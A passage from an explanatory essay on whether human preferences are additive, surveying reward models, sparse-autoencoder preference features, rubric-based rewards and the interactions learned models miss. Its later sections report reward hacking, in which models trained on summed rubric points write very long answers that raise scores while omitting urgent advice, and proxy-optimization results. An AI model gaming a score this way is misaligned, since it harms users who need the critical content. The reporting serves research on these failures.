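The score is additive in the features that the earlier layers learn during training, but a feature can depend on several outcomes at once. In the altered flat table, where a flat with all three merits is worth 13 instead of 10, adding a fourth outcome, "has all three merits", made a sum fit exactly. A network could learn that outcome as a feature by taking the larger of 0 and (central + large + cheap − 2). The score would then be additive in four features but not in the three outcomes that the flat-hunter would name.

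A weighted sum in a reward model's last layer is no evidence that people's values are additive, because training finds descriptions of the outcomes that make a weighted sum work. Philosophers do something similar when they add missing desires to the list of an agent's desires.

### What a fixed number of parameters can hold

Shenfeld and colleagues mostly use a network with half a billion parameters and a single linear layer on top. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 8 billion bits. A table of 0s and 1s over 33 yes-or-no outcomes has about 8.6 billion entries, so by the earlier counting argument, networks of this size can't represent most such tables. Texts differ in far more than 33 ways. If a reward model correctly predicts choices between texts that were not in its training data, people's preferences must have some regularity that training can find.

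The regularity needn't be additive. One unit like the one for the flats can represent the theatre company's play, which needs all five things to be ready. Two such units can represent the committee that needs six of its ten members. A network can store some high-order interactions with about as few parameters as it needs for additive weights, so its parameter count doesn't show how close people's preferences are to a sum. Researchers can test this by replacing the network with a small model over features that people can name and measuring how much accuracy they lose.

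### How many named features predict people's choices

In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues did this for seven datasets of choices between pairs of texts. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, to focus on subjective preferences.

The researchers used an embedding model (a network that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers) to turn both answers into lists, then subtracted one list from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, on these differences. It had 32 features for each dataset, of which about four were active for a typical pair. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which that feature was strongly active. The researchers then predicted people's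 choices with a logistic regression, which here is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of the features in place of d.

The accuracy measure was AUC, the probability that a pair in which answer A won gets a higher prediction for A than a pair in which A lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The 32 features had an average AUC of 0.672, and a reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the same choices, had 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

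Reducing the answers to 32 features caused less than half of the shortfall. The features kept 84 per cent of the predictive signal in the embeddings, so the embeddings must have contained roughly 80 per cent of the signal that the reward model captured. About 20 of the 33 missing percentage points were therefore already absent from the embeddings. The other 13 could come from interactions among the features or from features outside the 32. Adding a term for each of the 496 pairs of features to the regression would help separate these two causes.

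Some of the named features already contain interactions. In one dataset, a feature marks answers that comply with a violent or illegal request, which combines a fact about the request with a fact about the answer. If the list had "refuses" and "illegal request" as separate outcomes, no pair of weights could make refusing good for illegal requests and bad for harmless ones. The sum works as well as it does partly because some features already combine facts that interact.

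The weights also depend on the dataset. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, but less likely in a dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour. In another dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues think this happened because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, not because the annotators didn't care about it. A single additive model for all seven datasets would need interactions between features and datasets. Movva and colleagues instead learned 32 features separately for each dataset, or 224 in all.

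Still, the number of features per dataset is small, and fewer may be enough. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applies sparse autoencoders to six datasets, reports that 5 to 10 named concepts account for much of the signal. The features also overlap with the reasons annotators gave, where they explained their choices. Movva and colleagues found that 60 per cent of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33 per cent for four randomly chosen inactive features.

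In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked a language model to explain 18,319 choices between chatbot answers, which produced 4,469 distinct preferences. They merged similar ones and dropped those present in less than 1 per cent of the data, which left 21 categories, such as clarity, thoroughness and conciseness. These cover more than 89 per cent of the original preferences. When 50 human raters explained choices from the same dataset, they picked "other reason(s)" only 8 per cent of the time.

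But a list that covers people's reasons may not predict their choices. If someone wants answers to be both thorough and concise, we can't tell from the list whether they will choose a thorough answer or a concise one. We also need weights for the reasons, and possibly interactions between them.

### Compressing choices into written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) compresses a dataset of choices between answers into a short list of principles, such as "select the more polite output". A language model proposes principles that would explain individual choices. The method then merges similar principles and keeps those that best reproduce the data. It tests the list by having a language model use it to judge new pairs of answers.

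In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues drew up principles from 65 choices and tested them on another 65. Language models' choices matched people's about as often with the principles as without them. The models may already have reflected what people tend to like, so this result doesn't show whether the principles contributed anything. The researchers therefore reversed all the choices and repeated the experiment. The language model then matched 27 per cent of the reversed choices without principles and 66 per cent with them. With 324 choices for training and 324 for testing, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent.

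These results show that a short text can redirect a language model's judgements, but they are weaker evidence of how much of people's preferences the principles capture. Reversing every judgement that the model made without principles would match 73 per cent of the reversed choices in the small experiment and 66 per cent in the large one, both higher than the model achieved with the principles. Findeis and colleagues also warn that different lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well, and that a reward model with plenty of data may be more accurate.

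Their list isn't an additive model, because the language model determines how the principles combine. They mention an earlier "compositional preference model" by Dongyoung Go and others that is closer to additive. It scores an answer on 13 features chosen in advance and uses a regression to weight them.

All these methods rely on a large network to recognize whether an answer is clear, polite or sarcastic. The 32 weights or the handful of principles seem so compact because we don't count that network. Leaving it out is reasonable if many datasets share it. But comparing these methods with a 3-billion-parameter reward model is then misleading, because the reward model also uses its parameters to process the text.

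Some researchers build nameable features into the reward model itself. *SparseRM* (2025) scores answers with a single layer over features from a sparse autoencoder. One feature it uses to judge truthfulness is described as "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes features for calculation, programming, and ethical considerations such as privacy. It also reports that there are too many features for people to interpret by hand, so a language model has to describe them. A score can therefore be additive in nameable features and still need many of them.

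### How many judgements a reward model needs

Shenfeld and colleagues write that training a reward model often takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. This is very few for a network with billions of parameters, but the network has already learned to process language from a huge amount of other text, and the judgements only have to adjust it. The earlier rate for noisy answers, at least 64 comparisons per magnitude for a typical error of 0.25, therefore doesn't apply. It would require 192 billion comparisons for 3 billion parameters. The rate does apply to a regression with 32 named features, where it gives 2,048 comparisons.

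Thousands of judgements are still too many to ask of one person. Shenfeld and colleagues, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, therefore assume that everyone's rewards are built from the same few base functions:

r_i = λ1·φ1 + λ2·φ2 + … + λJ·φJ.

Many users share the base functions φ, which score an answer, while the weights λ are specific to user i. Choices by many users determine the base functions, so a new user only has to make enough choices to estimate J weights.

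To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues had language models simulate 84 users, each with two traits, such as preferring short answers or formal ones. After 10 choices by a new user, the personalized answers beat ordinary ones 83 per cent of the time, rising to 85 per cent after 20 choices. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to perform as well. This is an easy test, since each simulated user has only two traits to learn.

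Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. The program learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. Each volunteer then made 15 more choices between a personalized answer and the default answer of GPT-4o, a widely used language model at the time. They chose the personalized answer 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval, 57 to 77 per cent).

Fifteen answers can't determine the weights precisely. Even with only six weights, the rate above requires 384 comparisons of random pairs. But a rough idea of what the user likes is enough to improve on a response written for everyone. The program also asks about the pairs for which its prediction is most uncertain. With randomly chosen pairs, it took more than 40 answers to do as well as with 15 selected ones.

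With 40 answers per user, more than six base functions brought little further improvement. This doesn't show that people differ in only six ways. Each extra function adds a weight that the program must estimate from the same 40 answers, so the gains would level off even if people differed in many more ways. However, an analysis of the variation in the training data also levelled off at about six. (Much of that data came from simulated users as well.)

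The number of base functions, J, depends on how people's preferences differ, not on how many outcomes they care about. If every user had the same altered flat table, one base function would be enough, and it would include the bonus for having all three merits. J can therefore be small however the outcomes interact, as long as everyone shares those interactions. The base functions also aren't unique, because we can replace two of them with their sum and difference and adjust each user's weights to match without changing any score.

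*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes methods of this kind for estimating each user's weights in isolation and treating the estimates as exact. Information other than judgements can also help. A ranking method in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) needs no labelled comparisons from the user and matches the strongest factorized reward model on datasets from Amazon, Yelp and Google.

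Fitting one weight to each person sometimes improves predictions of their preferences. In one of Movva and colleagues' datasets, people disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Estimating only the weight on this feature for each person, from at most 16 of their conversations, raised AUC by up to 1.1 per cent.

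### Rubrics are additive by design

Developers can also write features down instead of learning them from choices. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a point value, so it is an additive model over binary outcomes. HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical chatbots, has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, or nearly ten per conversation.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use rubrics to train language models as well as to test them. A second language model, called the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If c_j is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

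(w1·c1 + w2·c2 + … + wk·ck) / (w1 + w2 + … + wk).

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man should receive in the first four hours of treatment for severe acidosis. The rubric has seven criteria, each with a label that determines its weight. An answer could give the right dose and show the calculation but explain little.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Points earned |
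|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | 0 |
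| Avoids giving the full amount without mentioning the risks | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 5.3 | 4.3 |

The reward is 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. Explaining the partial correction would add 0.7/5.3 = 0.13, regardless of what else the answer contains. Seven weights replace a table of 128 entries. The labels have only four possible weights, so each criterion needs only a label.

The criteria aren't fully independent, though. An answer that shows every step of the calculation also shows the formula, so it earns 1.7 points, nearly a third of the total, for the same work. This kind of double counting can also spoil a list of pros and cons. The last criterion contains an interaction, because an answer fails it only if it both gives the full amount and leaves out the risks. An answer that recommends the right dose can't fail this criterion, so it earns points twice for the dose. As with learned features,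 a sum over criteria can include interactions if someone writes them into the criteria.

The saving also applies to only one question at a time. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, for a total of more than 150,000 criteria. The trained model did worse when they used the same general criteria, such as "response is concise", for every question. General criteria miss what a particular question requires. A recommendation of 150 mEq is essential for one patient and wrong for another, so a single additive model for all questions would need interactions between the question and the answer's content.

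Some rubrics also depart slightly from a sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a common version in which penalties have negative weights and the final score can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. Once an answer has reached 0, a further penalty doesn't lower the score, so the effect of one penalty depends on the others.

The choice of weights seems to matter less than the choice of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with different versions of their rubrics and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Models trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2 per cent, and those trained with rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8 per cent. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 per cent. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts the same and changed only how to combine them. Neither changing the weights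 nor grouping the criteria in a hierarchy consistently improved the results. This agrees with Dawes's finding that equal weights can predict well when the right variables are used.

### Summed points or one overall score

A judge can read the whole rubric and give the answer a single rating instead of adding up points. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two methods and found that training with a single rating from 1 to 10 gave the best results overall. Models trained this way scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained with ratings from a judge without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control and interpret but sometimes brittle.

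The advantage of a single rating isn't direct evidence of interactions. A judge might combine the criteria in something close to a sum with better weights, give partial credit where a yes-or-no verdict gives none, or consider things the rubric leaves out.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* more carefully isolates the effect of adding up points by keeping the criteria and the training method the same. Its main experiment trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics, then measured it in two ways. "Coverage" is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each conversation, the kind of score that training was meant to raise. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria that reflect physician consensus, such as stating clearly that a patient needs emergency care.

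| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training on summed points | 32.1 | 26.0 |

Training with a single rating based on the same criteria recovered nearly 40 per cent of the lost appropriateness. Requiring groups of criteria to be met together, with their wording unchanged, recovered a third. Adding up the points therefore caused a substantial part of the loss, though most of it remained under either alternative. A language model, not clinicians, scored both measures.

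The harm also varied by subject. In blind comparisons without a rubric, two judges from different model families preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66 per cent of pairs and the other in 94 per cent. In creative and other writing, both almost always preferred the model trained on summed points. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about how overall and criterion-by-criterion judging compare across fields.

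These results are compatible with *From Structure to Validity*, where the way of combining verdicts hardly mattered, because that paper scored existing answers, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a model to raise its score. A sum can rank ordinary answers well and still be badly wrong about unusual ones. Training favors high-scoring answers, so it is more likely to produce the ones that the sum overrates.

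Summing with equal weights may also fail to give the criteria equal influence if the judge scores each one on a scale instead of answering yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that the gap between a judge's scores for meeting and missing a criterion can differ from one criterion to another. If a judge gives 9 for meeting one criterion and 2 for missing it, but 7 and 5 for another, the first counts three and a half times as much as the second. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid this problem but produce many ties. With seven equally weighted criteria, the 128 combinations have only eight different totals.

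Separate verdicts provide more information about each criterion than one overall verdict. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes this point with the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a judge compares two answers on originality alone, and their difference in originality shifts the log-odds of the judge's choice by some amount. If the judge instead compares them on ten equally weighted criteria at once, the same difference shifts the log-odds by only a tenth as much. The information is proportional to the square of the shift, so the overall comparison gives about a hundredth as much information about originality.

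For the total score, ten comparisons, one on each criterion, estimate the average difference about as accurately as ten overall comparisons, if the judge is equally reliable in both and most choices are close. The separate comparisons also show which criteria the difference comes from. But averaging them assumes that the criteria add up, while an overall comparison can reflect interactions between criteria if the judge takes them into account.

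### Utilities fitted to language models' own choices

Researchers can also ask language models to choose between outcomes and fit a utility function to the models' choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examines whether a consistent utility function can describe these choices and whether that function obeys the expected-utility rule for lotteries. It reports that more capable language models make more coherent choices.

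Coherence of this kind doesn't imply additivity, as the altered flat table shows. To test for additivity, a researcher has to combine outcomes, for example by offering a language model the same kind of coin tosses that revealed the interaction in the flat-hunter's values.

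## Which interactions do learned reward models miss?

A reward model may have enough parameters to represent an interaction and still not learn it from its training data. For example, a single unit in a network can represent the rule that the theatre company needs all five things to put on its play. But the model can learn this rule from people's choices only if some of the options include all five.

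### Rare combinations

Suppose people give a bonus to answers that meet k conditions together. A choice between two answers provides information about the bonus only if exactly one of them meets all k. Otherwise the bonus drops out of the difference between their scores. If each condition independently holds in half of all answers, exactly one of two answers meets all k with probability

2 × (1/2^k) × (1 − 1/2^k).

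This is 38 per cent for two conditions, 6 per cent for five and 0.2 per cent for ten.

One informative choice isn't enough to detect the bonus, because people choose inconsistently. Suppose the bonus adds 1 to an answer's score on the Bradley–Terry scale, which raises the chance that people choose it over an otherwise equal answer from 50 to 73 per cent. With 20 informative choices, the observed percentage has a standard error of about 11 points, so an increase of 23 points is only just detectable. The table shows how many comparisons it takes on average to get 20 informative ones.

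| Conditions that must all hold | Each holds in half of answers | Each holds in a fifth of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 260 |
| 5 | 330 | 31,260 |
| 10 | 10,250 | about 98 million |

Reward models are usually trained on thousands to hundreds of thousands of judgements, which is plenty for learning how two common conditions interact, but not for learning how ten conditions interact when each is fairly rare.

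Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that we already know the rest of the score and which conditions to examine. Twenty conditions contain 15,504 groups of five. If no group had a bonus and we checked 20 choices for each, about 320 groups would still seem to have one because people would choose the complete answer at least 15 times by chance. Developers can learn more from each judgement by writing an answer that meets every condition and comparing it with copies that each fail one, but they then have to guess which conditions interact.

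### Why gradient training finds some interactions first

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. This works best when a partial solution is better than none. If each of the play's five requirements is met half the time, a ready hall raises the chance of a performance from 1/32 to 1/16. A network can therefore improve its predictions by first learning a weight for the hall, then for the cast, and then for the two together.

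Parity, the rule for the lamp with several switches, offers no such partial solutions, since all the switches but one predict nothing.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, study this problem for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Other researchers had already built transformers by hand that compute parity, but training rarely finds them. Hahn and Rofin explain why using average sensitivity, which is the number of inputs that would change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all combinations of inputs. For parity over ten yes-or-no inputs, the average sensitivity is 10, because flipping any one input always changes the output.

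| The output is 1 when | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| All ten hold | 0.02 |
| One particular input holds | 1 |
| At least six hold | 2.5 |
| An odd number hold | 10 |

Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer is wide enough for its number of layers and its average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, tiny random changes to its parameters will substantially change its outputs on long inputs. The parameters that compute parity are therefore isolated points surrounded by much worse solutions, and gradient descent is unlikely to find them.

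In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the transformers that did learn parity became more fragile as the input grew. Those that learned majority or copied the first bit were far less fragile at every length. In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 entries of random 1,024-entry tables, then used them to fill in the rest. No method can predict the missing entries of a random table, but the transformers consistently filled them in with less sensitive patterns than the originals. This tendency was stronger when the training set was smaller.

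If the two outputs are written as 1 and −1, average sensitivity also equals the average order of the terms in the Fourier expansion, weighted by their squared coefficients. A bias toward low sensitivity is therefore a bias toward low-order interactions. If reward models have this bias, they will tend to treat outcomes as more additive than they are where the data are ambiguous.

The theory doesn't predict any difficulty with rules like the play's, since their average sensitivity is low. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on 256 to 65,536 examples, with inputs of 8 to 256 bits. The transformers learned to tell whether all, any or most of the inputs held. They failed to learn the parity of all the inputs, and couldn't even fit their training examples. But they did learn the parity of a few fixed inputs within a longer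 list, so the difficulty depended on the number of inputs that interacted rather than the length of the list.

Parity becomes much easier if the network can write down intermediate results. Hahn and Rofin had a transformer output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, so that each step depended only on the previous parity and the next bit. The transformer remained robust at lengths of around 300. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) describes the same benefit. A language model that writes out its reasoning before judging an answer can use this method, but a reward model that produces its score in a single pass cannot.

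Few people are likely to have preferences that resemble the parity of twenty outcomes. Vetoes and sets of requirements that must all be met are more plausible, and the main obstacle to learning them is the shortage of informative examples. A reward model must also recognize from the text whether each condition holds, a task these experiments leave out.

### Trained language models may depend on few interactions

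Interactions that a network has learned may be easy to find if there are only a few. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) hides some of the words or sentences in a text and records how a language model's output changes. Each part is either shown or hidden, so the full table for a text with n parts has 2^n outputs. SPEX chooses which parts to hide so that it can find the largest Fourier coefficients without checking every possible interaction.

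In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", an additive method gives "never" and "fails" separate positive weights, while SPEX detects the combined effect of the two words. The next table shows how much of the variance in the output each method reproduces when parts of the input are hidden at random.

| Text | Parts | Coefficients kept (average) | SPEX | Best additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
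| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 100% | 84% |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 150 | 93% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 71% | 59% |
| Questions about several articles | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 87% | 38% |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 63% | 53% |
| Questions about a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 55% | 48% |

For the longest reviews, SPEX does better than an additive model while using far fewer coefficients than there are words. Most of the interactions it finds involve fewer than five parts, but Kang and colleagues set it to look for interactions among at most about five, so larger ones could account for some of the variance it misses. Its perfect result for the shortest reviews is less impressive than it looks because an eight-word review has only 256 versions, and the method allows about 16,000 runs of the model for a text that short.

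Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups made by removing one word usually do too. In the film reviews and an image-captioning task, this held for more than 80 per cent of the smaller groups. ProxySPEX therefore fits decision trees, which build up interactions one input at a time. It needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for the same accuracy. About 200 coefficients were enough in both tasks. Butler and colleagues warn that the trees do worse when a high-order interaction appears without its lower-order parts, as parity does.

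These results concern interactions between parts of a prompt, not between outcomes that someone values. The coefficients also describe one text at a time, so a short list for each review doesn't imply a short list for all reviews. The language models in these experiments classified reviews, answered questions or matched captions to images, and none was a reward model. To study values with this method, researchers would have to switch outcomes on and off instead of hiding words, for example by rewriting an answer to make it accurate or inaccurate.

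### Testing two outcomes at once

We can test a reward model directly for an interaction by writing four versions of an answer to the same prompt. Suppose a patient asks about a medicine, and the versions differ in whether the dose is right and whether the instructions are clear. Clear instructions help if the dose is right, but could do harm if it is wrong.

| Version | Score that fits people's choices | Reward model's score |
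|---|---|---|
| Right dose, clear | 3 | 3 |
| Right dose, unclear | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong dose, clear | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong dose, unclear | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 2 | 0 |

This invented reward model gets three of the four versions right, but it predicts that people will choose the clear wrong answer over the unclear one 73 per cent of the time, when they do so 27 per cent of the time. A reward model with an interaction of zero isn't mistaken if people's interaction is also zero, so the test needs human choices between the same versions.

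Testing every combination of five conditions would require 32 versions of an answer. Testing for a rule that all five must hold takes twelve: one that meets every condition, one that meets none, five that each fail one and five that each meet one. If the reward model has learned the rule, going from five conditions met to four should lower the score much more than going from none to one raises it.

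None of the experiments described above tested a trained reward model in this way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a related test of rubric scores given by a language model. The test made small changes to answers in 300 clinical cases and measured how many points the summed score changed by.

| Change to the answer | Change in summed score |
|---|---|
| Mention a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
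| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | about +1 |

Removing the most important advice changed the score no more than rewording the answer did, and mentioning one extra item could easily make up for the loss. Small merits can therefore outweigh a critical failure in a summed score. A reward model trained on people's overall choices might behave differently, because people can take the failure into account when they choose.

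### What optimization adds

A missed interaction matters more once developers train a chatbot to raise the score, because training favours the answers that the score overrates.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a chest pain that is spreading to their arm, and a rubric gives one point for each of five criteria:

1. The answer clearly says to call an ambulance now.
2. It lists other warning signs.
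3. It names possible causes.
4. It suggests noting when the pain began.
5. It suggests questions for a doctor.

A short answer that meets only the first two of the five criteria scores 2/5 = 0.4. A long answer that meets every criterion except the first scores 4/5 = 0.8, even though it leaves out the one thing the person needs to know. Training on the summed score therefore favours the long answer.

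A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so training it means choosing between lotteries over combinations of criteria. Suppose the chatbot at first meets criterion 1, clear advice to call an ambulance, in 90 per cent of its answers and each of the other four criteria in 30 per cent. Its average score is (0.9 + 4 × 0.3)/5 = 0.42. After training, it writes longer answers that meet each of the other four criteria 95 per cent of the time but criterion 1 only half the time, which raises the average to (0.5 + 4 × 0.95)/5 = 0.86. The score has roughly doubled even though the risk of missing the necessary advice has risen from 10 to 50 per cent.

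The average of a summed score depends only on how often the chatbot meets each criterion, which is additive independence. For example, a chatbot that meets all five criteria half the time and none the other half averages 0.5. A chatbot that alternates between meeting only the first three and only the last two also averages 0.5, although it never gives a complete answer.

An answer that meets all five criteria gets the highest score, so training doesn't have to sacrifice the necessary one. That happens if the extra material crowds out or buries the advice, or if the other criteria are easier to learn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that a correct decision about urgency adds the same number of points to a sum as a reminder to drink water, if the two have equal weights. In its experiments, training on summed points made answers about four times as long. One reply to "My baby has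 a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the criteria that physicians had written for the case.

In a repeat of the training, the appropriateness score, which is based on physicians' separate criteria, fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, then more slowly to 23.8 by step 300. Length alone didn't explain the drop, since answers that were 42 per cent shorter were hardly any more appropriate.

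### When the score leaves out an attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze a related problem theoretically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes, but a robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of them. The attributes vary continuously, each has a minimum, and they compete for limited resources. The proxy is continuous and rises whenever one of its attributes does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

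The harm from leaving an attribute out of the proxy depends on what the person values. Suppose attributes A and B must sum to at most 10, and the proxy includes only A. If the true utility is A + B, neglecting B does no harm, because every unit taken from B becomes a unit of A. But if returns diminish, and the true utility is 2 − 2^(−A) − 2^(−B), an even split gives 1.94. The robot instead pushes B to its minimum to maximize A, which gives about 1 if that minimum is 0 and about −30 if it is −5.

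The second utility function meets the condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on costly optimization, which is that reaching any given level of utility requires every attribute to meet some threshold, however high the others are. For any level we choose, optimizing the proxy is then guaranteed to leave utility below it if the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough.

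Both utility functions in this example are sums of subvalues, so leaving out an attribute can be disastrous even without interactions. The theorem doesn't directly explain why a chatbot would stop meeting a criterion that its rubric includes. It applies better when the rubric omits something, such as whether the advice to call an ambulance is easy to find. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that Mahmoud and colleagues had observed a similar decline in quality and attributed it to incomplete rubrics. Its own results show that adding up the points is also part of the cause.

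*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy reward can fail badly even if it omits nothing. In its example, the proxy gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal that is valuable only as a means to the final one. Suppose reaching the final goal gives a reward of 1,000 but takes 100 steps each time, with no reward on the way, while staying at the intermediate goal gives 50 per step. Pursuing the final goal averages about 10 per step, so an agent that maximizes the proxy stays at the intermediate goal forever.

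### Vetoes, gates and groups

Several recent methods replace the sum with a rule that includes interactions. For the question about chest pain, the choice of rule changes which answer training favours.

| Scoring rule | Short answer (meets 1 and 2) | Long answer (meets 2 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Criterion 1 has weight 5 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Score is 0 unless criterion 1 holds | 0.4 | 0 |
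| Groups 1–2 and 3–5 count only if complete | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All five must hold | 0 | 0 |

A large enough weight on the necessary criterion can rank every answer that meets it above every answer that fails it, without any interaction, but someone has to know which criterion needs that weight. A veto also removes all credit for an answer that fails the criterion. *CARE* (2026) uses vetoes to stop models from exploiting a rubric, and multiplies the ordinary score by 0 if an answer breaks any of a set of additional rules. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed serious mistake cancels the credit for the final answer and for the criteria the response met.

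Vetoes increase the effect of a judge's errors. If a judge wrongly fails 5 per cent of the essential criteria that answers meet, and there are four per answer, 19 per cent of fully adequate answers score 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a slightly more tolerant veto. An answer can partly meet one essential criterion and keep its points, but it scores 0 if it fails one or only partly meets two.

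*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead uses a graph of how the criteria depend on each other, so an answer that fails one step can't get full credit for later steps that require it. Some other nonlinear rules leave interactions out. The method in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* adjusts each criterion's score separately and then adds the adjusted scores, so the effect of one criterion doesn't depend on the others.

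*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which divides the criteria into two to five groups matching stages of a task. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table below extends the earlier comparison of appropriateness and coverage for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
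|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Summed points | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Summed points with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

ProRubric improved appropriateness by 10.8 points over summed points, but an overall rating and partial credit within groups did almost as well, so strict all-or-nothing rules don't seem essential. They can also make learning harder. With a single group, in about two thirds of the sets of answers that the model generated for the same prompt, every answer received the same reward, so the model couldn't learn from those sets which answers were better.

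Every trained model in the table still gave less appropriate answers than the untrained one. ProRubric still adds points across groups, so a model can gain points by completing one group while failing another, as the long answer about chest pain does. Answers from the model trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

The best rule also depends on the task. On ResearchQA, where broad coverage is part of the aim, summing points did slightly better than ProRubric, by 62.9 to 61.1 with the 4-billion-parameter model and 65.8 to 64.9 with the 8-billion-parameter model.
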